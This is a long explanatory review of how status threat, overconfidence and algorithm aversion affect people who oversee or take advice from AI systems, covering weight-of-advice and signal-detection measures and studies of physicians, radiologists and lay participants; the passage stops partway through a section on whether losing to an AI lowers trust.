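# Status threat from capable AI and its effect on human oversight judgments

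## What overseers judge and how their errors are measured

An overseer is a person who decides whether to accept, reward or correct an AI system's output. Many overseers now check systems that outperform them, which can make them feel they have lost standing, a feeling called status threat. Psychologists and economists study whether such feelings distort how people use AI, and how much of the distortion comes from more ordinary causes, such as overconfidence.

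An AI company might pay a chemist to grade a language model's answers to chemistry questions. The model has been right more often than she has on past questions, and it now gives an answer that contradicts hers. She could reject a correct answer, or she could defer to the model and give an error an expert's approval. A single mistake of either kind proves little, because even a careful grader will sometimes reject a right answer or pass a wrong one. Under-reliance and over-reliance are patterns across many cases, in which a grader gives the AI's advice less or more weight than its accuracy warrants.

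Research on scalable oversight addresses her position. It studies methods meant to let weaker judges supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, such as debate, in which two AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that makes such methods necessary. People most want help from AI where expert judgment is scarce or unreliable, but they have to rely on human judgment to be confident that the AI remains reliable there. In the paper's first experiment, people without specialist training answered 55% of hard two-option questions correctly on their own, the model answered 75% correctly, and people who could question a model answered 71% correctly.

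Judgments like the chemist's are used to train models and to decide whether a system is good enough to rely on. In training, developers reward a model for outputs that people approve of, or train a second model to predict what people prefer and use its predictions in place of human judgments. Errors affect the two uses differently. In training, random errors by many graders largely cancel out, but a tendency that most graders share, such as marking down answers that make them feel foolish, would not. A model trained to predict their preferences would probably reproduce that tendency.

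### The advice experiment

Most measurements of how people treat a better adviser come from one laboratory set-up, the judge–advisor system. A participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. In a version that Leffrang, Bösch and Müller used in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, participants played the manager of a flood protection organisation. In each of ten rounds they forecast a river's water level, saw an adviser's forecast and could revise their own before learning the true level. Every centimetre of error cost them tokens that counted towards their pay.

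The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the person travels:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant first forecasts 100 centimetres, the adviser forecasts 160, and the participant settles on 118. The participant has moved 18 of the 60 centimetres towards the adviser's forecast, so the weight is 0.30. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the participant adopted it.

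The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate and erratic when the two are close, so researchers often discard such trials. People also sometimes move away from the advice or overshoot it, and Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reset those results to 0 or 1 in *Algorithm appreciation*. A more serious problem is that a mean weight can hide different behaviors. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that a mean of 0.3 may come from someone who always moves three tenths of the way to the advice, or from someone who ignores it on 70% of trials and adopts it completely on the rest. In their experiment with a machine adviser, most participants were best described as averaging their own estimate with the advice. An overseer who can only accept or reject advice cannot do this, so a mean weight from an estimation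 task does not translate directly into an override rate.

### How much weight advice deserves

A weight of 0.30 is too low or too high only against some standard. The simplest one treats both estimates as unbiased, meaning that neither runs systematically high or low, and treats their errors as independent. If the person gives the advice a weight *w*, the variance of the final error is (1 − *w*)² × own variance + *w*² × adviser's variance. *A selective review on calibration information from similar studies* (2021) gives the weight that makes such a sum smallest, and *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) applies the same rule to a person who weighs a group's opinion against their own:

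ideal weight of advice = own variance / (own variance + adviser's variance)

Suppose the participant's errors have a standard deviation of 30 centimetres and the adviser's have one of 15. The variances are 900 and 225, so the ideal weight on the adviser's estimate is 900/1125, or 0.8. The final error then has a standard deviation of about 13.4 centimetres, compared with about 21.5 at a weight of 0.3. Copying the adviser outright would give 15, so in this example total deference adds far less error than the usual weight of 0.3.

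The participant's own estimate still helps here, reducing the error from 15 to 13.4, but it helps much less as the adviser improves. With an adviser whose standard deviation is 5, the ideal weight is 0.97 and the best possible result is 4.9, hardly better than copying. Shared errors reduce the benefit further. If the errors in the first example had a correlation of 0.5, the ideal weight would be exactly 1. The case for a human overseer of a much more capable model therefore has to rest on the overseer's chance of noticing errors that the formula assumes away, such as a consistent bias, rather than on averaging two estimates.

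When the two parties are equally accurate, the formula gives an ideal weight of 0.5, but people typically give advice less weight than that. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The average weight was 0.32 for advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 0.37 for those with neutral descriptions and 0.48 for those whose descriptions suggested high quality. Some of the gap could arise because participants who don't know how accurate an adviser is cannot compute the ideal weight.

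Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*. Participants judged the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers. On average, the advisers were about as accurate as the participants. In the first experiment, participants had to learn each adviser's quality from feedback, and they gave the advice a mean weight of 0.36, below the benchmark of 0.5. In the second, they saw their own accuracy and the adviser's before each block of trials but still overweighted their own judgments.

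Zonca and colleagues designed the task to exclude social influences, such as the adviser's intentions and pressure to conform, but participants still discounted the advice. A low weight of advice is therefore not evidence of status threat. The experiment does not entirely rule out threat, since a person could privately resent losing to a dot-reading program, but nothing in the data requires that explanation.

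### Accepting or rejecting an answer

Overseers often face a yes-or-no decision. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell a signal from noise, is well suited to studying such decisions. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to the detection of inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. The theory separates two quantities that an accuracy score combines. Sensitivity is the ability to tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The override threshold is how much doubt a person needs before rejecting an answer. A person with a low threshold catches more errors but also rejects more right answers.

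Both quantities follow from two observed rates, the share of wrong answers that the person rejects and the share of right answers that the person rejects:

sensitivity (*d′*) = *z*(wrong answers rejected) − *z*(right answers rejected)

readiness to reject (*c*) = ½ × [*z*(wrong answers rejected) + *z*(right answers rejected)]

The function *z* turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A positive *c* means a low override threshold. Some papers use the opposite sign for *c*, so comparing results requires checking each paper's sign convention.

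*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI disagreed with a person, the person rejected its answer in 80% of cases where it was wrong, but also in 66% of cases where it was right. The 80% rate alone is therefore not evidence of good oversight. Put into the formulas, these pooled rates give a sensitivity of about 0.43, which is weak, and a *c* of about 0.63, which indicates a marked readiness to reject.

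The table shows what would happen in 100 disagreements if a feeling of threat lowered the override threshold by half a standard deviation without changing sensitivity. The AI is right in 62 of them, the same proportion as in the data of Berger and colleagues. Only the second row contains observed rejection rates; the other rows are calculated.

| Override threshold | Wrong AI answers rejected | Right AI answers rejected | Disagreements that end correctly, of 100 |
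|---|---|---|---|
| Lower, as threat might make it | 91% | 82% | 46 |
| As observed | 80% | 66% | 52 |
| Neutral | 58% | 42% | 58 |
| Person never overrides | 0% | 0% | 62 |

The threatened overseer in the first row catches more of the AI's errors than before, but is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones and is correct less often. A manager who counted only caught errors would conclude that the overseer had become more vigilant. Threat could also have the opposite effect, since a person who sees no point in competing with the AI may stop judging and move towards the bottom row.

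The bottom row has the best score even though an overseer who never overrides provides no check, so accuracy is a limited measure of oversight. The comparison assumes that rejecting a right answer does as much harm as accepting a wrong one. If accepting a wrong answer does more than about a third more harm than rejecting a right one, the observed behaviour beats total deference. An experimenter therefore has to specify how harmful each error is before calling any threshold mistaken, and in high-stakes oversight the two are seldom equally harmful.

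Accuracy scores can hide a change in the decision threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared AI support built around recommendations with AI support built around hypotheses. It reports similar overall accuracy under both, but people who received recommendations required less evidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same distinction between threshold and discernment to language models as overseers. It hypothesizes that longer displays of apparent rigour make them more ready to reject without necessarily making them less discerning. Neither paper studies threat, but both show why a study of threat should report the two kinds of rejection separately.

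### Kinds of status threat

Status threat covers different feelings that need not occur together. Ego threat is a threat to a person's view of their competence. A chemist can feel it when she is alone and a model solves in seconds a problem that took her an afternoon. Image concern is worry about how others will judge one's competence or confidence. She feels it when her manager can see how often she changed her answer to match the model's. If no one else could see her decisions, image concern should fade, but ego threat could remain.

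Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, studied workers who hoped that a good evaluation would bring them more work. A companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), found that image concerns made people hold back from AI recommendations even when the impression they made had no effect on their pay. The direction of the effect is not obvious in advance because, as Almog notes, heavy use of AI might look like technological skill, or like poor judgment and a lack of effort. An overseer might equally fear looking foolish for overruling a model that turns out to be right, and so accept too much.

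Threat to human distinctiveness is the sense that AI undermines what makes humans as a group special. People can feel it without being outperformed themselves. For example, news that a model composes good music might trouble a chemist who has never written a tune. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) discusses experiments, conducted shortly before ChatGPT made language models widely familiar, in which people read about AI advances. The article leaves open whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened. Even if they do, the feeling may change their opinion of humanity without changing their decision about a particular answer, and only an experiment that measures decisions can show whether it affects them.

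### Testing whether threat causes the error

To show that threat causes an overseer's error, an experiment must vary the threat while holding fixed the AI's accuracy and what the person knows about it. The second condition is easy to break. Telling participants that the model beats most experts may hurt their pride, but it also gives them a good reason to follow the model. These two effects can shift the weight of advice in opposite directions, and the experiment measures only their sum. Comparing experts with novices has a similar flaw, because experts may have more pride at stake but also know more, so the ideal weight differs between the groups.

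Changing only the adviser's label ensures that differences in the quality of the advice cannot explain the results. Logg and colleagues had 202 people estimate a man's weight from a photograph and gave all of them the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the truth. Participants who believed the advice came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, while those who believed it came from other people gave it 0.30. Participants' beliefs about the advice's quality could still explain this difference, because a label changes what people expect of an adviser as well as how they feel about it. The experiment therefore measures a response to the word "algorithm" but does not isolate threat.

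Almog hired 450 freelance workers to categorise images with AI recommendations and told them that an evaluator's feedback would help decide who was invited back at double the pay. The evaluator saw the accuracy of each worker's final answers and, for everyone outside a randomly chosen control group, how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers had the same task and AI, and knew that the evaluator was supposed to judge them on expected accuracy in the same AI-assisted task. A difference between the groups in their use of the AI can therefore be attributed to the evaluator seeing it. Observational data rarely isolate this effect. Almog cites research on judges whose use of algorithmic recommendations changed under public scrutiny, but the scrutiny came with an approaching re-election, so the judges' incentives changed too.

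Ego threat is hard to isolate in an experiment. *The Concept of Ego Threat in Social and Personality Psychology*, a review of the field's methods, finds that experiments meant to threaten self-esteem usually threaten a person's public image or sense of control as well. For example, someone who fails a test in front of a researcher is embarrassed as well as disappointed. A cleaner design would give people private feedback on an unrelated ability, randomly favourable or unfavourable, and then have everyone check the same AI answers with the same statement of the model's accuracy. Even if the threatened group then rejected more answers, that would not necessarily be an error, because people might accept too many without the threat.

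## Why people, especially experts, discount a better algorithm

People give good advice too little weight even when nothing seems likely to hurt their pride, as Zonca and colleagues found with their dot-reading advisers. Researchers have proposed several explanations besides status threat: people can see the grounds for their own answer but not the adviser's, they lose confidence in algorithms that make mistakes, they overrate their own skill, and they sometimes know things the algorithm does not. Status threat has to explain only the under-reliance that remains after accounting for these.

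### Seeing only one's own reasons

People tend to discount advice relative to their own opinion, which Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call egocentric discounting. *Seeking advice* describes it as the most consistent finding in research on how people revise their judgments. One explanation, which Yaniv (2012) restates, is that people can access their own thoughts but not the adviser's. A chemist who expects a reaction to fail can recall its mechanism and a similar reaction that failed last year. If a model tells her that the reaction will succeed without explaining why, she has evidence only for her own answer and may favour it without feeling threatened.

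If this explanation is right, people with weak grounds for their first answer should be more willing to change it. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, where crowdworkers classified paintings, city photographs, online comments and census records. The less sure they were of a first answer, the more likely they were to revise it after seeing advice.

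People often know roughly how much evidence lies behind advice even when they cannot see it, but they seem bad at taking that amount into account. Yaniv reports that participants gave other people's opinions about the same total weight whether there were two, four or eight of them. An algorithm may draw on thousands of cases, so a person who ignores the amount of evidence will greatly undervalue its advice. Zonca and colleagues' participants still overweighted their own judgments after seeing both parties' accuracy, so missing information does not fully explain the discounting.

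Egocentric discounting applies to all advisers, so it predicts that people will rely too little on AI, but not that they will especially dislike it. It also implies that people should give more weight to a language model that explains its reasoning than to a bare number, although none of these experiments tested that.

### Losing confidence after errors

Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. The loss seems to be steeper for algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as a business school's admissions officer and predict how well real applicants later did. A statistical model made predictions from the same application data. Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions, some made 15 themselves, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether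 their pay would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more applicants.

The model was more accurate, and participants in every condition would have done better to choose it, but those who had seen it perform were less likely to do so. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among people who had seen the model's. People who had seen only their own mistakes were not significantly less confident in themselves. The pattern recurred when participants ranked US states by airline passengers, even though their errors on that task were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both their own predictions and the model's had seen the model outperform them, yet as a group they were among the least likely to choose it.

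"Algorithm aversion" describes how people lose confidence in a model after seeing it err, though later writers often took it to mean a general dislike of algorithms. Logg and colleagues point out that participants who had not yet seen the model err either preferred it or were indifferent. The effect of seeing errors could matter a good deal for overseers, who see far more of a model's errors than ordinary users do because their job is to find them.

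One of the five studies bears directly on ego threat because participants chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, not their own. Seeing the model err still made them less likely to choose it. Betting on a stranger doesn't protect people's view of their own ability, although it might express loyalty to humans as a group. People did bet on the model more often against a stranger than against themselves, and Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among those whose forecasts the algorithm threatens to replace. They caution that this comparison is between separate experiments.

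Confidence alone could produce the same difference. In another of the studies, some participants earned money for any prediction within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others had to meet stricter rules. Those with the easier target were more confident in their own predictions (3.20 against 2.67), no more or less confident in the model, and less likely to choose the model. There is no obvious reason the payment rule would have changed how much losing to a model hurt.

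### A stranger's judgment or one's own

When people have no record of an algorithm's errors, they often prefer its advice to other people's. Logg and colleagues call this algorithm appreciation. After their weight-guessing experiment, they tested forecasts of song rankings and of whether one stranger would find another attractive. In each experiment, everyone received the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

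| Task | Participants | Weight of advice, "algorithm" | Weight of advice, human source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight, from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Songs' positions in the next chart | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The man's weight again, with one person as the human source | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited largely through a professional society for the study of judgment, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. These specialists predicted, on average, that human advice would receive 0.14 more weight than algorithmic advice, but it received 0.11 less. People still preferred the algorithm when they could compare the two sources side by side. Of the 52 participants who could choose their adviser, 39 chose the algorithm.

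Beliefs about who is good at a task seem to account for much of the preference. Vodrahalli and colleagues told participants that the advice was 80% accurate and varied only whether it appeared to come from people or from AI. For paintings, cities and incomes, participants thought AI would do better than the average person, and they acted on AI advice about six percentage points more often than on human advice. For detecting sarcasm, they thought people would do better and acted on AI advice about six points less often. Once participants had decided to revise an answer, the label made no detectable difference to how far they moved. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore describe advice-taking as two stages, in which a person decides whether to use the advice and then how much to change their answer. The source of the advice, and beliefs about that source, mattered in the first decision.

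The preference for algorithms weakens when the alternative is the participant's own judgment. Logg and colleagues asked 403 people to choose whose estimate would determine a bonus in the airline-passenger task. In the group whose alternative was another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% in the group whose alternative was themselves. They chose before attempting the task, so they had no estimate to defend. Confidence in the algorithm was almost the same in the two groups (3.72 and 3.80), but participants rated their own future estimate above a stranger's (2.86 against 2.53). They did not belittle the algorithm, as they might have if they had felt threatened by it. Instead, they showed a familiar form of overconfidence by rating themselves above other people.

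People, including those overseeing AI, can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it far too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 participants that the human advice was one person's guess and that the algorithm's advice was based on 314 people's guesses. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the person's a weight of 0.24. Logg and colleagues put the correct weights at 1 and 0.5, so participants underweighted the algorithm's advice by 0.66 and the person's by 0.26.

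### Overrating one's own skill

Lie detection is a good place to look for overconfidence, because laypeople do no better than chance at telling true statements from false ones. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people written accounts of events such as car accidents, each with a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector. The detector was right 89% of the time for about half the participants and 54% of the time for the rest. Its verdict appeared as a position on a slider from certain lie to certain truth, and participants answered on an identical slider.

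Participants working with the better detector did worse than the detector alone. Loconte and colleagues measured how well each set of scores separated lies from truths, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.90 and its users 0.76. Asked on a scale from 1 (the algorithm) to 10 (themselves) who had performed better, the users gave an average answer of 5.95, slightly on their own side of the midpoint. Those who rated themselves higher also departed further from the detector's verdicts, though the moderate correlation of 0.34 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

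Participants also departed further from more confident verdicts, especially confident accusations. Some of this may be arithmetic rather than defiance of an AI that seems overconfident. Suppose a person initially rates a statement 20 points to the truthful side of the midpoint and always gives the AI's verdict half the weight. If the verdict is 5 points to the lying side, the person's answer ends up 12.5 points from it. If the verdict is 45 points to the lying side, the gap is 32.5 points, although the person trusts the AI equally in both cases. Loconte and colleagues did not collect answers before participants saw the verdict, so readers cannot calculate the weight of advice to tell the two explanations apart. The researchers also suggest that people hesitate to accuse someone of lying because a false accusation has bad social consequences, and that people assume honesty unless they have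 a strong reason not to.

Accurate self-knowledge appears to make AI more useful. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people to judge whether the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. Some participants saw an AI's estimate for half the photographs. They knew that the AI was better than the average person and worse than the best. The remaining photographs allowed the researchers to measure each person's unaided accuracy and calibration, which they defined as follows:

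calibration = −|average confidence − share of correct answers|

Someone who is 80% confident on average but right 65% of the time scores −0.15, and a perfectly calibrated person scores 0. Among people of equal ability, a one-standard-deviation increase in calibration was associated with a 20% larger benefit from the AI. People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most. But low-ability participants tended to be poorly calibrated, so many of those with the most to gain missed part of the benefit. Caplin and colleagues estimate that without miscalibration, AI would narrow the gap between strong and weak performers nearly twice as much.

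Calibration was not randomly assigned, so another trait could explain part of the association. The measure also treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, since either can lead a person to combine two judgments badly. Still, the result suggests that a company could test its graders by asking how often they expect to be right when they disagree with the model, then comparing their answers with how often they were actually right.

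### What experts do

Lay participants have little professional standing to lose, so studies of experts are a better place to look for status threat. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online workers with 70 people who worked in US national security, many of whom made forecasts for their jobs. Both groups estimated a man's weight and the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by mid-2017. The lay group gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as algorithmic. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, less than the roughly 0.30 typical of such experiments.

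This discounting made the professionals' forecasts less accurate. With human advice the two groups forecast about equally well, but with algorithmic advice the lay group did better. Three events are a weak basis for estimating how much accuracy the professionals lost. Logg and colleagues scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla, 0.42 on Britain and 1.55 on sanctions, an average of 0.68, which is worse than the 0.5 that answering 50% every time would have scored. The professionals were right to be wary of some of this advice, although they could not have known which advice was poor.

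More experienced dermatologists were also less likely to act on advice, but experience had no significant effect on how much they changed their answers when they did. Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 37 dermatologists whether they would biopsy skin lesions shown in photographs, and gave them advice from a real AI model, labeled as coming from either a human or an AI. Participants changed their answers in 29.8% of cases with the human label and 29.7% with the AI label, and accuracy rose from about 68% to 74% in both groups. With only 37 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between the labels.

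The largest of these studies of professionals, *AI Adoption by Human Experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), found a marked difference. The participants were 372 primary care physicians from about a fifth of Denmark's clinics. Each read six descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection, estimated the probability of infection, saw a test result and estimated again. For some physicians the result came from a urine dipstick, which they use routinely, and for others it came from a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's medical history and the dipstick reading. Both groups learned that the result would be positive for 80% of infected patients and negative for 60% of uninfected ones.

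Physicians moved their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 41% less after an AI result. Much of the difference came from physicians who hardly responded. About 34% of those who saw the AI tool changed their estimate by less than three points in most cases, compared with 7% of those who saw the dipstick. This fits the two-stage account, in which some people never reach the stage of weighing the advice.

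The physicians who did use the AI tool responded to its positive results as strongly as others responded to a positive dipstick, but they misjudged its negative results, which are stronger evidence than positive ones given the tool's stated accuracy. For a physician who initially puts the chance of infection at 50%, the table compares the correct revised estimate with the estimates implied by Huang and colleagues' regression results for all physicians, including those who ignored the tool.

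| Test result | Correct estimate | After dipstick | After AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the error to training. Danish physicians learn as a rule of thumb that a negative dipstick reading helps to rule out infection, but they have no such rule for an unfamiliar AI tool, so they treat its positive and negative results as equally informative. The mistake affected treatment, as physicians were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic prescription after a negative result from the AI tool than after a negative dipstick reading.

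Physicians probably did not give the AI tool less weight to avoid counting the same information twice, though doing so could have been partly reasonable, because the tool drew on the patient's history and they had already read some of it in the case description. In the second part of the experiment, physicians saw an AI result and a dipstick result together. Those told that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account revised their estimates about as much as those told that the two were separate. In low-risk cases, adding a redundant positive dipstick to a positive AI result almost doubled the rate of antibiotic prescriptions. Physicians therefore double-counted the AI's evidence in this task after giving it too little weight in the other, and a wish to protect their standing does not readily explain the double counting.

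Radiologists made a similar mistake in an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023), which Caplin and colleagues summarise. The AI was more accurate than about three quarters of the radiologists, but giving them its assessments of chest X-rays did not improve their performance. They used the AI's assessments but combined them incorrectly with their own. Huang and colleagues report that the radiologists, too, treated overlapping evidence as independent, which is an easy mistake to make when they and the AI have examined the same image.

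Evidence from courts and hiring is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues cite Stevenson and Doleac's (2024) study of judges among those finding that experts miss the benefits of AI tools because they disagree with the recommendations or misuse the information. But a judge who overrules a risk score may know something the score omits, or may care about something other than the outcome it predicts. People also make errors when they have no professional pride at stake. According to Caplin and colleagues, Green and Chen (2019) found that online workers predicting loan defaults and court appearances could not judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own. In a hiring experiment by Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2024), participants who were more confident that they had picked the best performers were less likely to replace all their choices with an AI's. Caplin and colleagues also cite Hoffman,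 Kahn and Li's (2018) work on hiring when warning that overconfident workers may override very accurate predictions.

### Whether expert discounting is a sign of threat

These studies don't establish that experts resist AI because they have more standing to lose. None of them shows both that experts discount AI more than their knowledge justifies and that they do so for a reason other than confidence, habit or incentives.

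Experts should often give advice less weight than novices do, because the ideal weight of advice falls as a person's own accuracy rises. They may also have information the algorithm lacks. A physician who has examined a patient may have noticed something that the records omit, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that departing from an algorithm's recommendation is not necessarily an error in such cases. Their experiment avoids this problem because both groups read the same descriptions of imaginary patients. To judge a physician's overrides in a real clinic, a researcher would have to compare them with what later happened to the patients.

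Experts also discount advice from people. The national security professionals gave human advice little weight, and Logg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which experienced attorneys gave advice less weight than law students did. This is evidence against a reaction specific to AI. Ego threat could still play a part, because a correction from a colleague can hurt as much as one from a machine, or more. But a study that does not also test human advice cannot distinguish resistance to AI from resistance to advice in general.

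Judging by their own explanations, the Danish physicians who ignored the tool did so mainly because they doubted it. Those who mentioned its accuracy or its additional data were more likely to use it, and those who distrusted it or complained that they could not see how it worked were less likely to. One objected that it was "not a real tool but a computer program". Physicians who ignored it tended to work in clinics that made less use of technology, such as video and email consultations, but differed little from the others in age, sex or the quality of their prescribing. None mentioned liability. Huang and colleagues note that malpractice litigation is practically absent in Denmark and that approved devices do not create individual liability there, so fear of a lawsuit could still matter elsewhere. The researchers did not measure status threat, and the comments cannot rule it out, because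 a physician who feels belittled by an AI tool might well describe the feeling as distrust.

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, offers a formal way to separate doubts about an algorithm from dislike of it. In her model, an evaluator sees a piece of work, knows whether a human or an algorithm produced it, and forms an impression of its quality. The bias against the algorithm is:

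bias = *k* × (believed human ability − believed algorithm ability) + (dislike of using algorithms − dislike of using humans)

The factor *k* lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the quality of the work becomes easier to see. An evaluator who can tell exactly how good an answer is doesn't need to guess from its source, so bias from beliefs about the source disappears, but bias from dislike remains. Status threat presumably belongs with dislike, so the bias it causes should persist even when an overseer can fully verify an answer. Bias that fades as checking becomes easier is more likely to reflect doubts about competence.

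Antoniou tested the model on 349 people in Britain, who earned money for correctly marking five answers to economics questions as right or wrong. Everyone saw the same answers, but some participants believed economists had written them, some believed AI chatbots had, and some knew nothing about the source. Participants treated the answers alike whether they believed the source was human or AI, both on questions with a clear mathematical answer and on questions that called for judgment. This task is closer to an overseer's work than the tasks in the estimation experiments are, because participants decided whether to accept somebody else's answer.

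The result is evidence against a general aversion to AI. However, for the mathematical questions, Antoniou's equivalence test treated differences of up to 1.5 points on a scale from −5 to 5 as negligible, so it could have missed a moderate bias. Participants also gave no answers of their own, so the AI could not outperform or contradict them. The experiment therefore shows little about how experts react when a model disagrees with an answer they have just committed to.

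Overconfidence and threat may not be fully separate causes either. People may overrate themselves partly because an accurate view would be unpleasant, in which case some of the overconfidence in these experiments already reflects a need to protect self-esteem. Self-protection is unlikely to explain all of the overconfidence, because the easy-target study by Dietvorst and colleagues shows that confidence also depends on how difficult the task is. Only experiments that vary the threat can show how much it contributes.

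### Letting people adjust the answer

If people resist an algorithm because they want some control over the result, letting them adjust its output might help. In later work, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Adjusting a better algorithm's forecasts is preferable to rejecting it altogether, as long as the adjustments are small or well chosen.

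Loconte and colleagues describe an earlier lie-detection experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021), in which a detector was right 69% of the time on its own. When people could overrule it, or adjust its judgments within set limits, accuracy fell to about chance. A person with no ability to spot the detector's mistakes would have had to reverse half of its verdicts at random to lower accuracy that much. Adjustment improves a decision only if the person can tell, at least somewhat, when the AI is wrong, and people had almost no ability to do that on this task.

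Choosing whether to consult an algorithm is another form of control. Loconte and colleagues cite an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues (2024) in which people who asked to see a lie detector's predictions were more likely to follow its accusations than people who were shown the predictions automatically. Those who asked may have already trusted the detector more, so the choice itself may not have caused the difference.

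Huang and colleagues consider two ways to prevent the errors they found among physicians. A designer could combine every signal into a single AI recommendation and hide the separate signals, so that physicians could not count the same evidence twice. Alternatively, the AI could report only information that physicians do not already have, and physicians could be trained to combine it with their own. Hiding the signals would probably improve routine decisions if the AI is accurate, but it would remove much of what physicians could use to notice the AI's mistakes. Supplying new information and training people to use it is the safer design when an overseer is supposed to catch the tool's errors.

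## What happens when people feel outperformed or replaced by AI

A few experiments come closer to measuring threat itself. Participants imagine losing to an AI, getting AI help they did not request, or losing a client to an AI, and then report how they feel and what they would do. The predictions come from older research on how people react when another person outperforms them. There are two accounts of that reaction in the research, and they imply that an overseer would make opposite errors.

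### Belittling a superior rival or overrating it

In Abraham Tesser's self-evaluation maintenance model (1988), whether another person's success hurts depends on how close that person is and how much the skill matters to one's self-image. A chemist may be proud when her sister wins a piano competition, because she has no musical ambitions. But if a colleague who trained with her wins a chemistry prize she wanted, it will hurt more than if a stranger had won it.

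According to the model, people reduce the pain by distancing themselves from the rival, caring less about the skill, or belittling the rival's performance. A chemist who loses to a language model might avoid using it, decide that answering set questions is not real chemistry, or convince herself that its answers are shallow. Belittling the answers would lower her override threshold, so she would reject more correct ones. Caring less about the skill could make her check the answers carelessly, which would lower her sensitivity.

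Tesser's model concerns relationships between people, so it leaves open whether an AI counts as close. A language model has no shared past with the chemist, but it answers the same questions she does, which makes comparison easy.

Alicke, LoSchiavo, Zerbst and Zhang (1997) found a different reaction, which they called the genius effect. In their experiment, a confederate (someone secretly working for the researchers) outscored participants on a test of perceptual intelligence. The participants then rated the confederate's ability higher than observers did. Alicke and colleagues argued that this protects self-esteem, since a person can lose to a genius and still be well above average. An overseer who reacted this way to being outperformed by a model would overrate it and accept too many of its wrong answers.

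*The Genius Effect*, a reply to Alicke and colleagues, argues that people exaggerate the ability of those who outperform them because they use themselves as a yardstick, rather than to protect their self-esteem. Suppose someone believes she is at the 70th percentile of ability and loses to a rival she knows nothing else about. The rival could be anywhere between the 70th percentile and the 100th, so her best guess is the 85th. An observer who assumes she is average would guess the 75th. The same reasoning explains why people also exaggerate the ability of those they beat. She would place a defeated rival at the 35th percentile, and the observer would guess the 25th.

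The disagreement about motive matters for oversight. In this example, the loser rates the winner 10 points higher than the observer does, but she rates herself 20 points higher. She therefore sees a gap of 15 points between herself and the winner where the observer sees 25, and she may still give the winner's advice too little weight. The genius effect leads to over-reliance only if people raise their opinion of the winner more than of themselves, as they might when looking for an excuse.

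A loser can also point to the winner's advantages. If an opponent had better equipment, losing reveals little about one's own ability. Shepperd and Arkin (1991) found that people who were unsure of beating an opponent might give the opponent an advantage, which supplies this excuse in advance. Language models have obvious advantages over people in speed and in the amount of text they have processed. A chemist could attribute a model's success to these advantages without doubting her own talent or belittling its answers. Losing to it might then not bias her at all.

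### Whether losing lowers trust

In *Can Superior AI Performance in Unrelated Tasks Reduce People's Willingness to Collaborate with the AI?*, Asbach, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues (2025) asked 797 people to imagine that they had just finished a poker tournament in which an AI or a human had either matched or beaten them. Participants then rated how likely they would be to collaborate with that opponent on an unrelated task.

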